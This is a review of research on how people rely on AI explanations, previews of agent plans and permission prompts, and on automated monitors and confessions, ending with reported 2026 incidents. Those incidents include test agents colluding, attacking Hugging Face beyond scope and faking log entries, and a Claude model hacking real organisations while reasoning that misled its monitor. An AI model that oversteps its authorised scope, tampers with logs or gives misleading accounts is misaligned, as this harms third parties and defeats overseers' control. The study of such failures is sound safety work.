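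People's tendency to follow the AI increased most clearly with neutral explanations, and the effect seemed to fade when the explanations were extremely persuasive. Marusich and colleagues had expected it to grow as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People shown only the prediction had been better at sensing when the AI was wrong.

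This counts against the idea that people defer because an argument is forceful. So does the hiring experiment, in which three reasons produced no more agreement than one. Giving any reason seems to matter more than giving a strong case. However, the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated language that may have put people off, so a subtler argument could still have more effect than a neutral one.

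The effort of checking may be another cause. A reader has to follow a long trace closely to find a flaw in it, and accepting the answer is quicker. About a tenth of the full-trace group in the law-test experiment described the trace as a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". But average workload ratings were almost the same in all three groups, at 44 to 46 out of 100. This might be because many people skimmed the traces, or because the traces saved people as much effort as they added.

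Fernandes and colleagues treat their results as evidence against this account because they take it to predict that explanations which demand more effort will reduce overreliance, and their longest traces went with the worst results. But the opposite prediction is at least as natural, because a trace that takes longer to check gives people more reason not to check it. People's reports of how carefully they work do little to settle this, since participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking closely overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

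Effort cannot explain the hiring results so easily. Those participants had already made their own decision and needed only to remember that the AI lacked one of three ratings, but they still agreed with it more when they saw its reasons. Effort better explains why people miss gaps in an argument, because they have to work out what should have been there.

AI models also often failed to detect missing steps, but they did better with clearer instructions. In a test by Park and colleagues, a model given only a general instruction to find errors caught 31 per cent of the missing steps. When the instructions listed the kinds of fault to look for, it caught 79 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. Instructions that focused on missing steps raised this to 90 per cent, but the model also reported an error in half of the sound versions. Nobody has yet tested whether a similar checklist would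 help people who read an AI's reasoning while they work.

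## Cars and software agents that announce an action before taking it

People can ignore a chatbot's answer if they doubt it, but when a car changes lanes or a software agent deletes a file, the action takes effect at once, and an explanation afterwards may come too late to matter. Announcing the action first tells people what to expect and may give them a chance to stop it. Experiments with self-driving cars have mostly tested whether knowing what to expect helps.

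### Seven seconds' notice in a driving simulator

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested when a self-driving car should explain its actions. The researchers put 32 people in a simulator at the University of Michigan, a Nissan Versa surrounded by screens. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, during which the car drove itself and responded to three unexpected events.

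On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a recorded voice explained each action seven seconds before the car took it. On a third, the voice explained each action within a second after the car took it. On the remaining drive, the voice described a possible action, then asked for the driver's approval seven seconds later. If the driver refused, the car did not act.

| Drive | Events | One of the messages |
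|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Roadworks ahead; a swerving vehicle; a police car stopped on the shoulder | None |
| Explanation before | An oversized vehicle; heavy traffic; a police car approaching from behind | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| Explanation after | A police car stopped on the shoulder; a truck that stopped abruptly; a road hazard | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
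| Request for approval | A police car approaching from behind; unclear lane markings; a vehicle with flashing hazard lights | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car, their anxiety, their mental workload and how well words such as "reliable" and "intelligent" described the car. The researchers call this last rating "preference".

Participants trusted the car more when it explained its action beforehand than on any of the other three drives. They also preferred this drive to the ones with no explanation or a request for approval. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the four drives. When Du and colleagues averaged the two drives with explanations, before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation, so explaining the action was not enough by itself to raise trust.

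The paper also concludes that people preferred explanations before the action to explanations after it, but that difference isn't among the significant ones it lists for preference. The evidence for explaining first therefore comes mainly from the trust results.

Except on the drive where people could refuse, the explanations had no effect on what the car did, because the researchers had programmed its manoeuvres and participants could not take the wheel. Any benefit of hearing the explanation first must therefore have come from changing the driver's expectations. A language model's reasoning trace, by contrast, can change the answer that follows.

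It is uncertain whether drivers were less surprised. One of the seven trust questions asked how well people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment, but the paper reports only an overall trust score.

The events also differed between drives, which confounds the comparison. A truck stopped abruptly on the drive with explanations afterwards, while the drive with explanations beforehand included slowing down behind an oversized vehicle. A sudden lane change might reduce trust regardless of when the explanation comes. Rotating the same events through all four drives would have removed this problem.

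At the end, participants ranked explaining beforehand and asking for approval above the other two approaches for trust. The question described each approach in general terms, so these rankings depend less on the particular events. But people may have ranked the approaches by how sensible they sounded instead of by how the drives had felt.

### Expectations, control and culture

Du and colleagues based their predictions on uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people seek information about others to be less uncertain about how those others will behave. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, gave Newman an everyday example in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* If a friend who promised to come at two o'clock calls ahead to say they are running late, the call limits the loss of trust and may even increase trust. An excuse afterwards is less effective.

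Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) had made a similar argument in *Explanations and Expectations*, a pilot study with eight people. Average trust was 5.9 out of 7 on the drive with explanations beforehand and 5.6 on each of the other drives. None of the differences was significant, but the pattern was the same as in the larger study.

The theory fits the trust ratings but not all of the results. The researchers also used it to predict that advance notice would reduce anxiety and that drivers would trust the car most when they could refuse an action. Anxiety did not fall, and people trusted the car less when it asked for approval than when it announced what it would do. They also rated it as less intelligent when it asked, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself.

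Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review suggest that the content of an announcement matters too. In one, people who shared the driving with the car drove most safely when it explained both what it was doing and why, and least safely when it told them only what it was doing. In another, explaining afterwards why the driver had to take over made people feel they understood the system better but did not significantly raise their trust.

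*Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust* (Robert, Du and Yang, 2022) repeated the four conditions with videos in an online survey of 118 people from different cultural contexts. Participants from high-context cultures, where people leave more unsaid and rely on shared understanding, trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly, but only when it gave explanations. The difference was greatest when the car asked for permission. The low ratings for requests in the simulator may therefore partly reflect who took part in that study. Videos also poorly reproduce the experience of sitting in a car that suddenly changes lanes.

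Advance notice also requires the car to predict what is coming. At 60 miles per hour, it travels about 190 metres in seven seconds. The World Economic Forum (2019) points out in its account of the study that useful advance explanations will depend on better information about the road. The most startling actions may be the hardest to announce. A car can announce a detour minutes ahead, but it may have no time to announce a swerve around a truck that has just stopped.

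### Plans that people can read and change

Most software agents can wait before acting, so they have time to show a plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Three of the six initial plans were flawed.

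Gaole He and colleagues divided participants into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted a person's trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that experts had given full marks, or distrusted one that had received less.

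| Task | Initial plan | Calibrated trust in the four groups (%) | Correct outcome without user control (%) | Correct outcome with control of plan and actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21 | 78 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10 | 44 | 52 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97 | 95 | 82 |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90 | 98 | 90 |
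| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85 | 6 | 22 |

People trusted most plans, flawed or not. The plans were convincing, He and colleagues suggest, because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

Some of this trust was more reasonable than the scores suggest. The study counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was flawed by the experts' standards, but without user control it still led to a correct outcome 78 per cent of the time.

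The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial. The plan always failed unless someone changed it, but between 80 and 89 per cent of people in the two groups that could not edit it trusted it.

Editing the plan fixed a few of these currency exchanges but made some correct plans wrong. Across all six tasks, the outcome was correct 54 per cent of the time without user control, 47 per cent when people could edit only the plan, and 56 per cent when they could change both the plan and the actions. All four groups had a plan to judge, so the experiment tests the effect of letting people change a plan, not of showing one.

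Even with a high-quality plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 tasks, or about a third. In nearly all of these cases, it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, although the plan was sound. Current agents carry out such plans much more reliably, but this doesn't make flawed plans easier for people to recognise.

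### Fewer corrections, but similar surprise

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared working with and without a plan in Microsoft Excel. Each of 24 people did one task with an agent that asked questions and proposed a plan, and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table.

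With the plan, people spent an average of 1.4 turns correcting the spreadsheet afterwards, compared with 2.2 without it. But they took slightly longer overall, at 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8, and the finished spreadsheets were similar.

The agent's questions seem to have helped more than the plan. People answered 88 of its 99 questions, and 37 per cent of their new requirements came from those answers, while 7 per cent came after they saw the plan. Ten of the 24 people changed the first plan, and two edited its text directly.

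Kumar and colleagues also measured surprise, which few of these experiments do. Participants rated whether each spreadsheet was what they had aimed for or was unexpected. Ratings of the finished spreadsheets were nearly identical with and without a plan. However, people could correct their spreadsheets before rating them, so they may already have fixed some of the surprises. The study was also small.

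Reviewing an agent's plan carefully takes time. In *Waypoint* (2026), people reviewed a coding agent's plans either in its normal planning mode or with a tool for commenting on and editing them. Review and revision took an average of 8.2 minutes in the normal mode and 18.0 minutes with the tool, including the agent's revision time. Even with the tool, people checked only selected parts of the plans.

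### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many pause before certain actions and show a permission prompt with the command they are about to run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

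Most commands are routine, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

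Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because they were in a test environment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts wear people out, but notes that the automated check misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands.

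Similarly, in an independent survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code reviewers may therefore overlook commands whose effects never appear in the code.

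Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of problems they heard of and the number of actions they approved. The survey relied on developers' own descriptions of their habits, and the sample was not representative.

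People can also let an agent work without asking for approval and interrupt it if something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one user message), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

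Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise the agent, not losing interest in supervising it. This is plausible, but interruptions would probably increase somewhat anyway, because people who no longer approve each step have fewer other ways to object. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

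People object far more often after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The table combines its results for Claude Code with Anthropic's figures.

| When the user could object | How often they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing a plan | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Before a single action | 3% of permission prompts | Anthropic |
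| While the agent worked | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| After a turn ended | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because one turn can contain many actions and the two sources cover different users. Users could also object after a turn to poor code that no prompt would have revealed. Even so, Baumann and colleagues found about ten corrections or complaints after the work for every interruption during it. Users evidently had not stopped most of what they disliked in these sessions in advance.

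### What it takes to stop an unwanted action

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent plans to find large files, delete those nobody needs and report the result. If the user approves the plan, the agent will delete the only copy of last year's accounts. Showing the plan can prevent this only if several conditions are met.

The plan has to name the specific action. "Delete files that nobody needs" sounds harmless, and only a list of the files would show that the accounts are among them. Plans often leave out such details to stay readable. Kumar and colleagues, for example, told their agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and to omit low-level details. A permission prompt is more specific, but it may show a long command that the user doesn't understand.

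The agent also has to keep to the plan. It could delete a folder that was never on the list, or delete the accounts after the user has removed that step. Kumar and colleagues first used one agent for both planning and execution, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was supposed to be planning. They then built a separate planning agent without tools for editing spreadsheets. Removing the tools is more reliable than telling the agent not to use them, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the plan once work begins.

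A plan or prompt only helps if the user reads it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention. One often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. People may not notice that their attention has slipped, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), so telling them to be careful may not help much.

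The user must then recognise the problem. Someone who doesn't know that the accounts have no backup could read the full list and still approve it. Actions that look reasonable separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent might request permission to open a customer file and later to send a report to an outside address, which together could leak private data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

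Finally, the user needs time to object. A plan or prompt that waits for an answer gives them that time, but a live view of the agent's work may not. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs and saw each agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Half of the Claude Code turns that Baumann and colleagues studied lasted about 20 seconds or less.

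The chance of preventing an unwanted action can be written as a product:

*P*(prevented) = *n* × *r* × *s* × *t* × *k*.

Here *n* is the chance that the display names the action, *r* that the user reads it, *s* that the user recognises the problem, *t* that they object in time, and *k* that the agent obeys. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If all five are 90 per cent, the user prevents only 59 per cent of unwanted actions. If *s* falls to 20 per cent and the others stay at 90, the user prevents only 13 per cent. A more detailed plan would then help little unless it made the problem easier to recognise.

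In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This is only a correlation, but inspecting the changes may have helped by giving developers something specific to check.

A plan can also help people who didn't spot a problem in it. Participants who supervised the website agents often stopped a task when an action wasn't what they expected. Someone who has read that an agent will only list files has a reason to stop it when it starts deleting them. Here the plan makes the surprise more noticeable, which is useful if the user can still intervene.

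### When the explanation comes afterwards

If the agent explains the deletion only afterwards, the user can no longer prevent it, but a prompt and accurate list of the deleted files could help someone restore them from a backup. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its developer service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude judged each action individually, with limited context. It suggests that people could reverse most unwanted actions if they learned of them soon enough.

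Code is often especially easy to repair, because developers can review an agent's changes before adding them to a project. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions developers saved. An explanation written after the code can still help a developer reject it before anyone uses it, but an explanation written after a command has erased a database is too late to prevent the deletion.

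An explanation given after the action can also help with the next attempt if it identifies the real cause. Suppose the agent deleted the accounts because nobody had opened them for six months. If it says so, the user can tell it not to treat old files as unwanted. If it cites the folder's size instead, the user may set a size limit, and the agent could still delete other old records.

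## Automated monitors that read reasoning, and confessions made afterwards

An automated monitor checks each permission prompt as thoroughly as the last and reads long traces in full. In the Claude Code test, Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands, while most human testers let them through. A company that shows its customers only summaries of the reasoning can still have a monitor check the full text. But a monitor could also check only an agent's actions, so the reasoning is useful only if it adds information that the actions don't provide.

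### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

Several 2026 papers measure this with tests from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In each test, one model reads another's output and tries to detect something about its behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types of test. In intervention tests, which resemble the hint experiments, the monitor judges whether the reasoning shows an outside influence on the answer. Process tests check whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve a task. In outcome-property tests, the monitor tries to predict something about the final response without seeing it.

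Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs. Most of the leading models they tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing each word. It compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did much worse than the other two. In several examples from one small model, the reasoning linked a hint to the model's choice but the final answer did not, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. Young's hint experiments showed the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B.

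OpenAI has since released much of the test suite and added results to its safety reports for models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so other developers can report comparable figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is one of the newest to do so. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on one test of whether a model games its task. Equal scores do not show how much misbehaviour a monitor would miss in either model.

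*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets out two conditions under which this kind of monitoring can work. The harmful action must require reasoning, and the model must write that reasoning in a form the monitor can read. An action that needs no planning may leave no sign in the trace. A monitor that reads only the trace would also miss a harmful response if the model had planned a safe one.

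### Counting true and false alarms

The usual score for a monitor multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable behaviour that it leaves alone:

score = sensitivity × specificity.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that sees only its actions flags 20 of these runs, and a monitor that also reads its reasoning flags 40, so their sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.8. Each raises a false alarm in 19 of the other 950 runs, so both have a specificity of 931/950, or 0.98. Multiplying sensitivity by specificity gives the first monitor a score of 0.39 and the second a score of 0.78.

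The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. In this example, 40 of the second monitor's 59 alarms are real. If the agent misbehaved in only 100 of a million runs, the same monitor would catch 80 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 250 would be real, but the score would still be 0.78. This is a practical concern for large companies. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months.

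*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) discusses a further difficulty with intervention tests. A monitor should flag answers that the hint caused, meaning answers the model would not have given without it, but no single run can show whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 21 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it. The hint probably caused about 15 of the 21 answers, but nobody can tell which 15. Researchers can therefore estimate a monitor's sensitivity across many runs but cannot check each verdict.

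Chance can also make a hint look more influential than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* addresses this by using one set of responses to choose the problems on which the hint had an effect and a separate set to calculate the score. If the researchers used the same set for both, they would tend to choose problems where random variation had exaggerated the effect.

### Confessions with a separate reward

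A monitor or a person can also read a model's confession, a report it is asked to write after answering on whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing it admitted changed the reward for the original answer.

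Suppose a model has to solve a puzzle without looking up the solution, but looks it up anyway and gets full marks because the grader does not notice. If the model lost those marks for admitting this, training would teach it not to admit it. If the answer and the admission are rewarded separately, the model keeps its marks and gets a further reward for admitting what it did. The method relies on telling the truth being easier than inventing a lie that earns the same reward, which is more likely when the misbehaviour is blatant.

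OpenAI reports that, on average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That figure counts cases in which the model behaved well, so it understates the share of violations that went unconfessed. The model would have hidden or overlooked 22 per cent of its violations if it misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, and about 9 per cent if it misbehaved in half of them. Joglekar and colleagues also report that the model often confessed honestly before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

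A low rate of missed violations means little unless false confessions are also rare. A model that confessed to everything would miss no violations, but its confessions would be as uninformative as Qwen3-8B's explanations after its explanation training, which routinely cited the user's opinion as the cause.

Confession training gives the model no incentive to misbehave less. In the puzzle example, the model gets the highest reward by cheating and then admitting it. A confession can still protect the user if the product collects it before delivering the answer, because the product can then discard the answer and try again. But a confession cannot undo a command that an agent has already run.

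The two OpenAI papers use different tests and scores, so their results do not show whether monitoring or confession catches more misbehaviour. The two methods may work best together. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

### Agents that wrote down what they were doing

Security incidents in 2026 showed what monitors and follow-up questions can reveal outside prepared tests. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had begun exchanging messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given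 impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The agents' reasoning was often frank. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had alerted one.

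In this case, the agents' reasoning may have been a better record than their action log. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering that log, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained fake entries, all of them small tests. The agents showed no such interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the fake entries, unless OpenAI was describing other runs.

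Nobody used this information in time. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had focused on coding inside the company, not on research tests like these. An OpenAI team had also noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff looked into it and decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

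OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and the June alert shows that people can receive a warning and still misjudge it.

Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts afterwards using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were too long to read by hand. These agents also made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Fortune (2026) concludes from these problems that monitoring reasoning may not be an effective defence. This overstates the evidence, because reconstructing how hundreds of agents worked together over several days is much harder than flagging one agent's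 statement that it is acting without permission.

### Reasoning that misled its readers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No monitor caught these incidents as they happened. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts.

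In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public website while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first took this as evidence that the model believed it was attacking a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

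Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action taken during the incident, one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent in the reasoning it wrote at the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

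The reasoning would also have misled a monitor. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor for sabotage and recklessness, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In Guan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, reasoning generally helped the monitor.

The table shows how two of Anthropic's safeguards would have dealt with the three incidents the company studied in depth. The action check, which Claude Code uses, blocks dangerous commands before they run. The reasoning monitor reads transcripts afterwards. Neither was running during the incidents.

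| Model | Actions the check would have blocked (%) | Would the reasoning monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66 | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | Yes, with about half of the actions during the attack flagged |
| Internal research model | 7 | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Monitors therefore needed to see the reasoning to catch the internal model, but seeing it made Mythos 5 harder to catch. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate if either raised an alarm. This would produce more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flagged 2 per cent of acceptable runs, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag about 4 per cent.

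### Asking the model separately

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at many points and asked the models about what they were doing. This allows a direct comparison between a model's reasoning and its answers about the same behaviour. The answers differ from the confessions that Joglekar and colleagues studied because the models had no special training and the questions came partway through the task.

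The answers sometimes revealed more than the reasoning. Just after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of replays that its actions might affect real systems, but the figure was close to zero by the time it carried out the plan. A reviewer who asked early enough could have had a warning, but one who asked afterwards would probably have received a denial.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

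Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 per cent of replays. When asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. The second question may have drawn out the truth or signalled the expected answer. Either way, asking only the first, general question would have falsely reassured a reviewer.

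The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a security test, the model acted outside the test's scope, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

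The reasoning contained a warning here too. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent considered it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub is the website that hosted the project), but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual transfers of data, as its *Incident Report* recounts, rather than by reading this reasoning.

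Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated settings for AISI. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often gave invalid grounds for treating those people as simulated. Asking the model separately could therefore reveal a danger that it dismissed in its reasoning, but its answer predicted its behaviour poorly.

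### From an alert to a stopped action

A monitor that reads a transcript afterwards can detect misbehaviour but cannot stop it. To prevent an action, a monitor has to judge it before it runs, or someone has to respond to the alarm while the agent is still working. Human approval of plans also has to happen in time to prevent the action.

According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents graded each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended, and the company planned to add checks before actions ran. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In severe cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been quick enough to interrupt an attack that lasted days, but far too slow to stop a single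 deletion. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

Blocking an action immediately may not stop a model from trying again. In a small number of replays, Anthropic blocked Mythos 5's actions and let it continue. It often tried similar actions, which the check blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. The check would have stopped few of the internal model's actions, possibly because the check's instructions allowed the normal activities of a hacking exercise.

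This last problem is hard to avoid in security tests, where permitted behaviour looks much like forbidden behaviour. Anthropic's misuse filters would have stopped all three incidents, but the instructions for almost any hacking exercise trigger them, so the company does not use them in these tests. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that tests should never run without monitoring. Some monitoring seems a reasonable minimum, but OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert shows that monitoring alone is not enough.

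### Making misbehaviour rarer

Detecting or blocking an action does not make a model less likely to attempt it, and writing more reasoning does not necessarily do so either. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning could be more likely to join the message board and the attack. Those agents also had longer to work, so the reasoning itself may not have been the cause. But the result complicates the finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, since the runs with the longest traces may also have the most misbehaviour.

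In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software used in its public coding product reduced their tendency to break into other systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. The choice of task also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Removing impossible tasks might have prevented much of the trouble without anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

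Well-timed reminders also worked. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of cases. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40 per cent of cases.

Reasoning traces can reduce misbehaviour indirectly, by helping developers see what to fix. When OpenAI reviewed old traces, it found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The company is now changing its training to discourage such behaviour. It has to do this carefully, because training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative.

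Anthropic's newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the security test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that improved training is responsible but has not identified a single cause. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the figures may not show how often they would cause harm in a real system.
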